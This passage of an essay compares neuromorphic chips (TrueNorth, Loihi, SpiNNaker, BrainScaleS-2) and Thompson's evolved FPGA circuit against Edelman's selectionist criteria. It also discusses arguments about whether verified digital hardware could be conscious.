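Before IBM had a TrueNorth chip, it wrote Compass, a program that simulates the chip's cores on a conventional supercomputer. Preissl and colleagues reported that Compass matches the chip's functions one to one. An article on the 2014 launch that Portside republished quotes the chip's designers as saying that networks on TrueNorth "match spike-for-spike with Compass".

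To make the chip and the program match, Preissl and colleagues avoided analog neurons, which would have varied from chip to chip, and gave both the same kind of pseudo-random number generator, so that even "random" events would agree. An earlier prototype core was also fully digital, and Arthur, Ben Dayan Rubin and Imam (2012), in *Building block of a programmable neuromorphic substrate*, credited the core's one-to-one correspondence with software to that design.

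The equivalence let programmers write applications long before the first chips came back from the factory. It also gave the engineers a standard for testing the chip's logic. Modha offered a $1,000 bottle of champagne to anyone who could find a bug in the design before manufacture, and nobody won it.

Building the chip certainly makes the network run faster and on less power. On a supercomputer with 262,144 processors, Compass simulated 256 million cores with 65 billion neurons, wired according to a map of the long-distance connections in the macaque brain. It ran 388 times slower than real time. A TrueNorth chip runs its million neurons in real time on less than a tenth of a watt. Modha estimated that a conventional computer would need 12 gigawatts to simulate a network with as many synapses as the human brain in real time, whereas the brain uses 20 watts. These figures support the modest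 claim that Clancey recommended to Edelman, that some capabilities may be practically impossible on some hardware.

On the organisational reading, building adds nothing beyond that. Compass and TrueNorth run the same network, so if the network had the right selectional organisation in one, it would have it in the other. On the physical reading, the two could differ in a way that matters, because 4,096 cores working in parallel are physically different from a supercomputer simulating them. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, gave a general reason to take this possibility seriously: two systems can produce the same outputs while their internal organisation differs radically, as when one looks up every answer in a stored table. But nobody could detect the difference from the spikes. If TrueNorth were conscious and Compass were not, the two would still produce identical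 records of neural activity and identical reports of any experience.

### TrueNorth on a mountain trail

Jeffrey Krichmar, who had built brain-based devices with Edelman, later ran his own laboratory at the University of California, Irvine. In 2017 Tiffany Hwu, Krichmar and two colleagues mounted a TrueNorth board on a small wheeled robot that used an Android phone as its camera. They first drove the robot by hand along steep mountain trails, recording the camera images and steering commands. On a conventional computer, they trained a convolutional network, a standard type of network for recognising images, to predict the command from the image. They then copied the trained network onto the chip, which ran from the robot's battery, and the robot followed the trail by itself. The group believed this was the first time a TrueNorth chip had controlled a moving robot in a closed loop, in which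 each movement changes what the camera sees next.

Darwin VII ran on a cluster of Pentium computers, which was much less brain-like than the trail robot's neuromorphic chip, but its learning was much closer to what Edelman wanted because its connections changed while it moved around. The trail robot's connections were fixed before it set off. Its training was also instruction in a strong sense, because every picture came with the answer a human driver had given, and Edelman ruled out external criteria for a system's categories.

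Krichmar's laboratory also designed a route planner made of spiking neurons. A wave of spikes spreads over a map of the terrain. Connections across difficult ground have longer delays, so the wave reaches the goal first along the easiest route. The delays can change with experience of the terrain. In 2018 the group tested the planner on an outdoor robot, which kept to smooth roads to save energy or cut across grass to save distance. The group described the method as suitable for neuromorphic chips, but its learning did not depend on such a chip.

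Loihi can in principle combine the two advantages, using reward signals to change connections on the chip while a robot acts. There is little evidence so far that this works for demanding tasks. Hunter and colleagues described reinforcement learning on neuromorphic hardware as under-validated for continuous control, meaning tasks such as walking, in which movements vary smoothly. They trained a spiking network on a conventional computer, not a neuromorphic chip, to make a simulated two-legged walker cross uneven ground, and compared it with an ordinary network of the same size. With the largest networks, the spiking version succeeded in 70 per cent of cases and the ordinary one in 80 per cent, but the difference was not significant. The spiking networks took about three times as long to train on average.

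While this system trains, two additional networks, called critics, estimate how good each action is, and their estimates guide changes in the spiking network. After training, the engineers discard the critics and put only the spiking network on the chip, so the finished robot would have no value system.

Engineers have used learning on Loihi to correct a robot arm's movements while it works. The learning signal is the measured error between the arm's intended and actual positions, which indicates the direction in which the network should change. A value signal in Edelman's sense indicates only that something important has happened. A closer match to Edelman's idea would be a robot like Darwin VII with its repertoire on a Loihi chip and a taste signal driving the reward trace. The chip's design does not rule this out for a network the size of Darwin VII's, which was small by the standards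 of these machines.

Edelman's Neurosciences Institute took part in the programme that produced TrueNorth but did not work on the chip. The programme, SyNAPSE, which the American defence research agency DARPA launched in 2008, funded competing teams. The institute was part of the team led by HRL Laboratories in Malibu, and Edelman and Krichmar were both members of that team. According to Modha, IBM's partners were five universities, a start-up company and two national laboratories, none of them an independent research institute.

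### The five tests

| Test | TrueNorth | Loihi and Loihi 2 | SpiNNaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selection | No: users load both wiring and strengths | Users load the wiring; experience can change the strengths | As for Loihi |
| 2. Physical variation | No | No | No |
| 3. Parallel, continuous reentry | Parallel, but in steps of 1 millisecond | Parallel, but in steps of varying length | Parallel, but usually in steps of 1 millisecond |
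| 4. Value-driven change | No | Possible, with weights stored as binary numbers | Possible, in software |
| 5. No lossless copy | No: copies are exact | No: copies are exact | No: copies are exact |

TrueNorth fails the test of selection, going by IBM's own description of how to program it. *Cognitive computing programming paradigm* calls the chip "fully programmable" in both its "physiology" and its "anatomy", meaning the settings of the neurons and the connections between them. This is the opposite of "built, not programmed". A user could load a large population of randomly varied circuits into TrueNorth, which would resemble a primary repertoire, but nothing on the chip could then select among them. Loihi and SpiNNaker could do the selecting. In all of these machines, the variety would come from numbers that somebody wrote in, as it did in Edelman's simulations.

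TrueNorth's neurons run in steps, at 1,000 ticks a second, and their potentials do not leak between ticks. DarwinWafer also runs in time steps and has a hierarchy of controllers to keep them in order. Writers on machine consciousness often describe neuromorphic chips as more continuous than they are. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) states that such chips have no central clock and that each artificial neuron runs on its own continuous timeline. Modha also wrote that TrueNorth has no clock. Both statements have some basis, because the network between TrueNorth's cores works without a clock and the chip has nothing like the fast clock that drives an ordinary processor.

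One TrueNorth core can send a spike to another and receive a reply in two ticks, or two milliseconds, whereas a single exchange between two areas of Darwin VII took about 400 milliseconds. TrueNorth could therefore complete more than a hundred exchanges in the few hundred milliseconds that Edelman and Tononi allow for integrating the dynamic core. Reentry simulated this way need not be too slow, but it would still happen step by step, so it would not count under the physical reading.

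Loihi does best on value-driven change. It passes on the organisational reading and, unlike Darwin VII, would not need a separate computer. It comes a little closer than Darwin VII to passing on the physical reading, because each core stores its weights in its own memory beside the circuits that use them, but a stronger synapse is still only a larger binary number.

The trail robot could work only because its network could be copied exactly from another machine. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton uses the term "mortal computation" for the opposite case, in which what a system has learned depends on its particular hardware and is lost with it. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, argued that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one and nobody could program it. If that is right, TrueNorth is a poor candidate for consciousness, because its makers designed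 it so that other machines could reproduce everything it does.

### Does a verified chip leave room for consciousness?

In *The case for neurons* (2024), Johannes Kleiner and the physicist Tim Ludwig give a further argument against consciousness in digital chips, based on how manufacturers test them. They prove that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, which is a large assumption, then AI systems that run on verified processors are not conscious. The argument applies whatever network the chip runs.

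Consciousness is dynamically relevant if it makes a difference to how a system changes over time, compared with what a theory that leaves consciousness out would predict. Kleiner and Ludwig explain the idea with a car. A heavy box in the boot is relevant to the car's motion because it alters the car's path round a bend, while the colour of the seats is not relevant.

Verification has two stages. Before manufacture, engineers check by simulation and formal proof that the design will do what its specification says. Afterwards they test the finished chip. Write k_comp for the series of states that the specification prescribes, and k* for the series that the chip actually goes through, described at the same level. Verification is meant to guarantee that

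k* = k_comp

Suppose that consciousness is dynamically relevant at the level of the computation. A conscious chip would then depart from its specification at some point, so that k* ≠ k_comp. A verified chip never does this, so it is not conscious.

Consciousness might instead act lower down, on the electrons in the transistors, without disturbing the computation. To cover this possibility, Kleiner and Ludwig assume that when people ask whether an AI system is conscious, they are asking about something that depends only on its computation. If the chip is conscious, then any physical process that carries out the same computation must be conscious too. That includes the process physics would predict with consciousness left out. Consciousness would be present in that process but make no difference to it, which contradicts the claim that consciousness is dynamically relevant.

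If the argument works for ordinary processors, it works for digital spiking chips. Kleiner and Ludwig include any processor that engineers have designed and verified, and TrueNorth's agreement with Compass is a clear example of k* = k_comp. TrueNorth's pseudo-random numbers do not exempt it, because its specification fixes them too. Learning does not exempt Loihi either, because its specification determines how each weight will change. SpiNNaker runs on ARM processors, and an ARM instruction set is one of Kleiner and Ludwig's examples of a specification. SpiNNaker can lose packets when traffic is heavy, so it does not always behave as intended. But Kleiner and Ludwig answer that such errors are mostly random, while the effects of consciousness should be systematic.

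Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that if consciousness needs analog processing, digital AI is ruled out, but neuromorphic AI might still be conscious. This applies only to hardware with analog neurons, not to chips that have a neuromorphic layout but operate digitally.

The theorem's weak point is its premise that consciousness is dynamically relevant. Kleiner and Ludwig claim only that this is plausible. They reason that experiments on consciousness rely on reports, such as pressing a button when one sees a flash, and that these reports would be worthless as evidence if being conscious of the flash made no difference to the button press. A functionalist can accept this and still reject the theorem. On a functionalist view, consciousness is a certain kind of organised activity in the brain, and that activity causes the button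 press in the way neuroscience already describes, with no departure from the predicted course. Ma and Kanai's position fits this reply. They observe that calling a voltage "1" is a convention, but that whether the voltage opens a gate is a physical fact about the device. If consciousness consists in causal organisation of this sort, a chip that follows its specification could be conscious, and its consciousness would take effect through the same physical processes that carry out the specification.

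Edelman's view was close to this. In *Wider than the Sky* (2004) he held that the activity of the dynamic core is causal, and that this activity entails conscious experience, which causes nothing by itself. Kleiner and Ludwig explicitly exclude cases where consciousness is grounded in a physical process in this way from their definition. Edelman's theory therefore does not meet the theorem's condition, and the theorem does not determine whether a selectional system on a digital chip would be conscious.

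Someone who takes the physical reading can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by rejecting Kleiner and Ludwig's extra assumption. The physical reading holds that whether a machine is conscious depends on physical processes beneath the computation, and the assumption excludes this. Without the assumption, the theorem still rules out a consciousness that changes which spikes a chip produces, but not one whose effects stay below the level of the spikes. Such a consciousness could never influence what the machine did or said.

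*A falsifiable causal argument for substrate independence* starts from a similar premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. It assumes that experience can influence behaviour, and that the brain affects behaviour only through which neurons fire and when. It concludes that the pattern of spikes is sufficient for every aspect of consciousness that can affect behaviour, in which case a digital chip with the right spikes would be conscious. This conclusion does not follow from the premises, because spikes may carry the effects of experience without being enough to produce it. Similarly, a fever affects a thermometer only through the mercury, but warming the mercury with a match does not cause a fever.

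*On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) also denies that present computers could have a consciousness that affects what they do, but on the grounds that they are deterministic. Their circuits follow a fixed path from input to output, and nothing in them amplifies small physical events into large ones. Kleiner and Ludwig, by contrast, think a deterministic system could be conscious. They think the problem with a processor is that engineers design and verify it to ensure that it follows a formal description that leaves out consciousness. Nobody has verified a brain in this way, so their theorem does not apply to brains. It is also unclear how the theorem would apply to a chip with analog neurons, since engineers can test such a neuron only to within a tolerance, and no specification determines exactly what it will do within that tolerance.

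## BrainScaleS-2: analog neurons that learn on the chip

BrainScaleS-2 is a mixed-signal chip from Heidelberg University whose neurons represent their states as voltages rather than numbers in memory. The chip also has digital processors that can change the connections while the neurons run, so it combines physical neurons with learning.

### A neuron made of voltages and currents

As in other mixed-signal chips, the membrane potential is the voltage on a capacitor. That voltage changes at a rate proportional to the total current flowing in, as in the standard model of a nerve cell's membrane. *An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array* (Aamir, Stradmann and colleagues, 2018) describes the rest of the basic circuit. Incoming spikes trigger pulses of current that charge the capacitor. When its voltage reaches a threshold, another circuit sends out a digital pulse and briefly holds the capacitor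 at a reset voltage.

Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022) write in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* that "no differential equation gets solved" while the network runs. Pfeil, Jordan and colleagues (2014), who used an earlier Heidelberg chip called Spikey in *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks*, call this emulation to distinguish it from simulation in software.

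The full-size chip uses a richer model, the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire neuron:

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + gΔ·exp((V − V_T)/Δ) − w + I

τ_w dw/dt = a(V − E) − w

V is the membrane potential, C the capacitance, g the leak conductance, E the resting potential and I the input current. The exponential term produces the steep rise at the start of a spike. V_T sets the voltage at which the rise begins, and Δ sets how sharp it is. The adaptation current w builds up as the neuron fires and makes further firing harder. The constants a and τ_w set how strongly and how quickly w follows V. At each spike, V drops to its reset value and w jumps by a fixed amount b.

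Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues (2022), in *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon*, explain which part of the circuit produces each term:

| Term | Circuit element |
|---|---|
| C dV/dt | A capacitor of up to about 2.5 picofarads |
| Leak, −g(V − E) | An amplifier whose output current is proportional to the difference between V and E |
| Exponential | A single transistor working below its threshold, where its current grows exponentially with voltage |
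| Adaptation, w | A second capacitor; one amplifier charges it according to V, and another lets it decay and passes a matching current to the membrane |
| Jump b at each spike | A short pulse of current onto the second capacitor |
| Input, I | Circuits that smooth the current pulses from the synapses |

The exponential transistor directly uses Carver Mead's original idea. The Heidelberg group runs many of the other transistors above threshold, where they work faster. Because the chip uses small capacitors and large currents, processes that take milliseconds in a brain take microseconds on the chip. This speed-up of about a thousand times does not depend on the size of the network.

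Each chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, or 256 synapses per neuron. The synapses are only partly analog. Each stores its weight as a six-bit binary number, from 0 to 63, and a converter turns that number into a current pulse of proportional size.

A digital core can use one circuit to update many neurons in turn, but an analog neuron cannot be paused or shared, so a larger network needs more chips. In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) describe a case designed for 24 chips, with about 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapses. On a four-chip prototype, a spike took 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to get from one chip to another. They expect to join at least 120 chips in a rack, with more than 61,000 neurons and 15 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point has nearly 20,000 times as many neurons as that rack would. In *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based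 Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) present a design for faster connections that would carry a spike between neighbouring routing chips in as little as 16 nanoseconds. So far it has been tested only in simulation. The design resends faulty configuration data but not lost spikes, because they expect a brain-like network to tolerate losing a few.

### Identical designs, different neurons

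Small manufacturing differences can have large effects on how often a neuron fires. Consider a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that resets to 0 volts and receives a steady input, which would bring its voltage to 1.2 volts if it never fired. The time T between its spikes is

T = τ ln[1.2 / (1.2 − V_th)]

where V_th is the threshold and τ is the membrane time constant, here 8 milliseconds. A neuron with the intended threshold of 1 volt fires every 14.3 milliseconds, or 70 times a second. If the threshold comes out 5 per cent too high, at 1.05 volts, the interval grows to 16.6 milliseconds and the rate falls to 60. If it comes out 5 per cent too low, the rate rises to 80. All three neurons have the same design and the same input.

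Detailed simulations of other analog neurons show a similar spread. *Ultra-Low-Power FDSOI Neural Circuits for Extreme-Edge Neuromorphic Intelligence* (2020) reports simulations of 500 copies of one circuit set to fire at about 70 spikes a second. Their firing rates had a standard deviation of 9.26 spikes a second, or 13 per cent, mostly due to the leak and the comparison with the threshold. The spread can be much larger in circuits that run on extremely small currents. In simulations for *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025), firing rates varied by 36 per cent at currents of trillionths of an ampere, and a few neurons fired in bursts instead of at regular intervals. Larger currents greatly reduced the problem but used more energy.

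Calibration removes most of this variation. Each neuron on the full-size BrainScaleS-2 chip has its own 24 analog settings. Calibration software measures a neuron's behaviour, adjusts the settings to bring it closer to a target, and measures again. The neurons end up behaving similarly, though their settings differ. Billaudelle and colleagues calibrated 128 neurons this way, and all of them could reproduce a set of firing patterns known from biology, with slight differences in the number and timing of spikes. Each chip has to be calibrated separately because it has its own pattern of mismatch.

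Calibration does not remove temporal noise, the fluctuations from heat and electrical interference that make a neuron respond differently to the same input at different times. Pfeil and colleagues found that two runs on Spikey with the same configuration and stimulation generally produce different activity. No program can therefore reproduce an analog chip's activity spike for spike, which Compass does for TrueNorth.

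### Learning to play Pong

The alternative to calibration is to let learning compensate for the mismatch. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, tried this on a prototype with 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses. The chip learned to play a simplified version of Pong, the early video game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball.

The playing field had 32 columns, with an input channel and a neuron for each. The channel for the ball's current column sent a train of 20 spikes to all 32 neurons, and the paddle moved towards the column of the neuron that fired most often. The connections had random strengths at first.

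The reward R depended on the distance d, in columns, between the paddle's target and the ball:

R = 1 − 0.3d if d is 3 or less, and 0 otherwise

A perfect aim earned 1 and an aim two columns off earned 0.4. Each synapse contained an analog sensor, which added charge to a capacitor whenever the neuron fired soon after an input spike. A processor on the chip read the sensors and changed every weight w according to the rule

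Δw = β(R − R̄)A

Here A is the sensor's reading, β is the learning rate, and R̄ is a running average of past rewards for that position of the ball. If R̄ was 0.4, a perfect aim gave a factor of 0.6 and strengthened the synapses that had helped cause it, while a complete miss gave −0.4 and weakened the synapses that had helped cause the miss. Loihi's reward rule has a similar form, but stores its record of recent spikes as numbers instead of charge.

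After 50,000 rounds, which took 25 seconds, the calibrated chip aimed well enough to catch the ball from 93 per cent of the columns. With uncalibrated time constants, the figure was 80 per cent. Simulating the same number of rounds on one core of a conventional processor took 40 minutes. The chip used 57 milliwatts.

Learning depended on temporal noise. The noise made a neuron's spike count vary from trial to trial, so the paddle sometimes moved to a different column for the same position of the ball, and the learning rule could reinforce moves that earned more reward than usual. A simulation with identical, noiseless neurons never did better than chance. When Wunderlich and colleagues added artificial noise to the simulation, it learned faster than the chip and ended up playing better, so the variation did not have to come from physical noise.

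They also tested how closely the learned weights fitted the particular neurons. They took weights that the chip had learned without individual calibration, switched learning off, and randomly reassigned the neurons to different columns. The share of columns from which the paddle would catch the ball fell from 85 to 47 per cent. After another 50,000 rounds of learning, it recovered to 81 per cent.

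Neurons that fire easily need weaker connections from inputs that should not trigger them. In the trained network, the weights of unrewarded connections correlated with how much input each neuron needed to fire (r = 0.76). Wunderlich and colleagues concluded that learning can largely replace the calibration of individual neurons. Neurons with different thresholds and weights did equivalent jobs, which is a case of degeneracy, but a modest one because the differences in weights mostly cancelled the differences in thresholds.

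### Rewiring the synapses

In the Pong experiment, every input was connected to every neuron, and only the strengths of these connections changed. In *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system*, Billaudelle, Cramer and colleagues (2019) also changed the wiring. Each synapse on the chip stores a label and responds only to spikes that carry the same label. The processor can switch a synapse to a different input by overwriting its label.

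The task was to sort 150 iris flowers into three species by the length and width of their petals. The network had one neuron for each species and 48 input units, each of which responded most strongly to flowers near a randomly chosen petal size. Of the 144 possible connections, only 18 existed at any time, six for each neuron. During training, extra "teacher" spikes made the correct neuron fire. The weights followed this rule:

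Δw = αf − βνw + γη

The term f is larger when the neuron tends to fire just after the input does. The middle term weakens each synapse in proportion to its weight w and the neuron's firing rate ν. η is a random number, and the constants α, β and γ set the size of each effect. After every five passes through the training data, the processor removed synapses whose weights had fallen below a threshold and replaced each one with a weak connection to another input chosen at random.

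On average, five of a neuron's six synapses settled on informative inputs, while the sixth kept switching between the other inputs. The network correctly classified about 92 per cent of the flowers it had not been trained on. In another run, the experimenters moved all the input units to new random positions after 200 passes. Accuracy dropped to about chance, then recovered as the old connections weakened and the processor replaced them.

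This looks more like Edelman's selection than Pong does. Connections arise at random, and the useful ones survive without anyone specifying which ones. But the teacher spikes supplied the correct category for every training flower, which is the kind of external criterion Edelman ruled out. The initial repertoire was also small, because most candidate connections were created only after an earlier one had failed, whereas Edelman's variant circuits all exist before experience selects among them. A pseudo-random number generator chose the candidates, so the most important variation came from software.

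### Mismatch as a primary repertoire

Device mismatch shares some features with Edelman's primary repertoire. It is physical, nobody specifies it, and it exists before the chip learns anything. Pfeil and colleagues compare it with the variety in biological networks, where neurons differ widely in connections, time constants and firing rates.

The Pong results suggest, however, that mismatch was only noise around a single design. Calibration raised the success rate from 80 to 93 per cent, and the noisy simulation without any mismatch did better still. If selection had depended on mismatch, removing it should have made learning worse. The experimenters had also assigned each neuron to a column in advance, so learning could not match neurons to the jobs that suited them. Learning instead drew on variation in the random starting weights, which were numbers, as in Darwin VII, and on the neurons'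 trial-to-trial fluctuations.

In the rewiring experiment, mismatch made some of the synapses' sensors more sensitive than others, and their synapses could have kept growing stronger for no good reason. Billaudelle and colleagues capped the readings to prevent this. Calibration and caps serve much the same purpose as the conventions by which, as Edelman noted, computers ignore small physical deviations.

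Other experiments have put mismatch to use. *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (2022) reviews work in which mismatch provided the varied responses needed for regression, a method that fits a pattern by combining many different signals. Identical neurons would all give the same signal, leaving nothing to combine. Learning in such a system gives more weight to some of the existing variants because of how they differ, which is much closer to how a repertoire works.

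Even so, mismatch varies the properties of single neurons, whereas Edelman's repertoire consists of neuronal groups with different internal wiring. The smallest groups he described had about 50 cells, so a BrainScaleS-2 chip can hold only about ten groups. A rack of 120 chips could hold around 1,200, which could differ in wiring as well as components. But someone would have to load that wiring, probably from a random number generator, and mismatch would only add to the variety already in the wiring.

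### A learning rule written in C

The learning rule for Pong was a C program that ran on a small general-purpose processor beside the neurons. *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (2020) notes that the same processor also simulated the game. It moved the ball and paddle, calculated the reward and kept the running averages.

The Heidelberg group chose this arrangement deliberately. In the earlier BrainScaleS-1, long-term learning followed a largely fixed rule based on the timing of spikes. According to *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020), the group considered this inflexibility a conceptual weakness from the start of the project. BrainScaleS-2 users can write their own rules, and *Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware* (Spilger, 2024) introduced a framework for describing the network and its learning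 rule together. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) describes a newer version of the chip, in which the processors can change the properties of the neurons as well as the weights.

A programmed learning rule does not make the whole system programmed in the sense Edelman objected to. Brains also change their synapses by rules that depend on chemistry and that the animal does not learn. Edelman's own robots used programmed rules, and he could give the same defence here, that the program describes how synapses change, not which neuron should follow which ball. The organisational reading requires nothing more of the rule.

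BrainScaleS-2 only partly meets the stricter requirements of the physical reading. A sensor physically records which synapses helped to make a neuron fire. The strength of a synapse is also more physical than on Loihi, which adds a weight to another number. On BrainScaleS-2, doubling a weight roughly doubles the current that flows into the neuron. But to update a synapse, the processor converts the sensor's charge to a number, does arithmetic and writes the result to memory. A computation therefore determines which connections become stronger, and Kleiner and Ludwig's argument about verified processors could apply to that computation even if it does not apply to the analog neurons.

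A fixed circuit could carry out the learning step without a program, and BrainScaleS-1 came closer to that. If the physical reading is right, replacing the fixed rule with a programmable one was a move away from a conscious machine, although it made the chip much more useful for research. This seems odd, because the two versions could learn exactly the same things whenever the program followed the fixed rule. Someone who holds the physical reading has to accept this conclusion or explain why a programmed learning rule matters less than a programmed neuron.

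### A fast nervous system in a slow world

Edelman wanted a machine with a body that acts in the real world, but a thousandfold speed-up makes this difficult. The network would finish responding to camera input before the robot's wheels had moved much. Late in training, Darwin X typically took 224 seconds to find its hidden platform, which would be equivalent to more than two and a half days at the network's faster speed.

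One solution is to speed up the world by simulating it. In Pong, the whole environment was a program. Pehle and colleagues also describe a simulated bee that wanders away from its nest, finds its way back and then circles it. A complete trip took 200 milliseconds, equivalent to 200 seconds for a real bee. Edelman's recipe for simulated animals allows an invented world, provided it is independent of the creature. But Krichmar and Edelman's objection to simulated worlds has some force here, because the same small processor simulates the world and changes the synapses.

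Another solution is a very fast body. Pehle and colleagues report an experiment in which two arms, driven by the kind of actuator that positions hard drive heads, moved a light sensor over a screen. A network with four output neurons steered the sensor towards the brightest point. Even these arms could move back and forth only about once every 10 milliseconds, or 10 seconds on the neurons' timescale, so the chip was controlling them "in slow motion".

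Stradmann and Schemmel (2024), in *Closing the loop*, connected the chip to an electric motor instead. Six analog neurons received the motor's angle as spikes and switched the currents in its coils, and a signal could leave the chip and return in 1.2 microseconds. The motor and its sensor are a physical body of a sort, and the motor's behaviour changes what the neurons receive next.

The chip did not learn from value signals while it controlled the body in either case. An evolutionary search on another computer found the weights for the light sensor, and the motor's network learned by supervised training to copy a conventional controller. Stradmann and Schemmel suggest that their set-up could be used for learning on the chip. That would combine learning with control of a body, as Edelman's robots already did, although a spinning motor offers much less to categorise than a pen full of blocks.

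The third option is to slow the neurons down. Ilmberger and Schemmel note that the speed-up can be adjusted within limits. The neurons in the Pong experiment had a target time constant of 28.5 microseconds. Billaudelle and colleagues measured a maximum of about 915 microseconds on the newer circuit, which is 32 times slower but still about 30 times faster than the biological equivalent. Other analog chips run at the speed of the brain. Synapses on the DYNAP-SE chip have time constants of about 30 milliseconds (*Robust neuromorphic coupled oscillators for adaptive pacemakers*, 2021). The difficulty with a body therefore comes from Heidelberg's decision to build a fast research tool, not from a limitation of analog neurons in general.

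### The five tests

| Test | BrainScaleS-2 |
|---|---|
| 1. Selection | Possible for strengths and, with the rewiring program, for connections; users can also load both |
| 2. Physical variation | Yes in the neurons and sensors, though most experiments try to remove or compensate for it |
| 3. Parallel, continuous reentry | The hardware allows it, apart from digital spike transmission; the learning experiments above did not use it |
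| 4. Value-driven change | Yes on the chip, but a digital processor calculates each change |
| 5. No lossless copy | The stored numbers copy exactly, but the behaviour does not |

Analog neurons do not guarantee selection, because BrainScaleS-2 can be a selectional system or a fast calculator depending on what its users load. Pehle and colleagues also trained it to recognise handwritten digits by having a conventional computer calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error. In another mode, they turned off the spiking and used the chip to multiply matrices for an ordinary neural network. The chip then recognised 98.0 per cent of the digits, compared with 98.1 per cent for the same network on a conventional processor.

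The Pong and iris networks had no loops, so they had no reentry. Pehle and colleagues describe other networks on the chip whose neurons feed back to each other, where activity can outlast the time constants of single neurons. These loops are within one population and do not link separate maps, such as one for vision and one for touch. Two chips could each hold such a map. A signal would take at most 2.6 microseconds to make the round trip between them, equivalent to 2.6 milliseconds in a brain. About a hundred round trips would therefore fit into the time the dynamic core has to integrate its activity.

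It is less clear whether those exchanges would be continuous enough for the physical reading. The neurons' voltages change continuously, but spikes between chips travel as digital messages, and the circuits that carry them tick every 8 nanoseconds. That corresponds to 8 microseconds in a brain, less than a hundredth of the length of a spike. Spikes in the brain are also all-or-nothing events, so it would be hard to argue that rounding their timing so slightly destroys reentry. BrainScaleS-2 could probably pass this test on either reading if someone built the right network on it.

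How well the learned state can be copied depends on calibration. When Billaudelle and colleagues copied their trained iris network to four other groups of neurons on a calibrated chip, accuracy changed by only 1.2 per cent. In the Pong experiment, moving the weights to different uncalibrated neurons nearly halved performance. Engineers can therefore make the learned state less dependent on a chip's particular components by calibrating the chip more carefully, or more dependent by relying on learning to compensate for more of the differences between components. Even without calibration, this dependence is easy to overcome, because the weights preserve most of what was learned and another set of neurons can adjust to them with 25 seconds of training.

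## A circuit evolved on a chip: selection acting on hardware

On BrainScaleS-2, users choose the network and mostly try to cancel the physical differences between its neurons. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, described a circuit that nobody had designed and that relied on the physical details of its chip. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* reports the first experiment in which a computer evolved such a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip, testing every candidate on the physical chip rather than in simulation.

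### Telling two tones apart without a clock

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose user loads a string of bits to set what its logic gates do and how they connect. His chip had a 64-by-64 grid of cells, and he used a 10-by-10 corner of it. Each cell could perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours and pass signals on to them. A string of 1,800 bits specified the whole circuit.

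The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson supplied no clock or external components. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to pass through a cell, while one cycle of even the faster wave lasts about 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought a hundred cells could not distinguish waves so much slower than the cells themselves.

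A desktop computer ran a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It started with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and calculated a score:

F = |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀| / 10

S₁ is the output voltage added up over all the bursts of the 1-kilohertz tone, and S₁₀ is the same sum for the 10-kilohertz tone. The constants k₁ and k₂ ensure that a circuit that just passes its input to its output scores zero. The best string entered the next generation unchanged. The other 49 strings came from parents, and the computer was more likely to choose parents with high scores. It usually spliced two parents together, then flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each child.

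None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. The best one produced a constant 5 volts, and its score came from noise. After 220 generations the best circuit was more or less copying its input, and by generation 3,500 its output looked perfect apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The run took two to three weeks.

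As the circuit evolved, its output went through waveforms that Thompson said would seem absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly, so its output normally settles at one of two extremes. A clock gives gates time to settle before their inputs change again. Thompson's circuit had no clock, and its gates formed loops whose voltages could vary continuously. The genetic algorithm kept whatever scored well.

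### Cells that were not connected

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many of them as possible at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no path through the chip's wiring by which they could affect the output. Holding most of them constant still caused a few stray pulses or a short delay, and the circuit's performance collapsed when he did this to one cell whose own output went nowhere.

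Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later tests suggested that the cells fine-tune the delays of signals passing nearby. The tests also showed that the circuit was inactive during each input pulse, yet responded to the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of its end. The chip must have kept some trace of the elapsed time, perhaps a slowly changing charge, but nobody has identified it. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

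IBM could simulate TrueNorth exactly, because nothing outside the chip's specification affected the result. Thompson's circuit used a property that was not in any specification. A simulation that included that property might still work, but nobody knew what to include.

The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip was at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. In each case, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong voltage a small part of the time.

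When he loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

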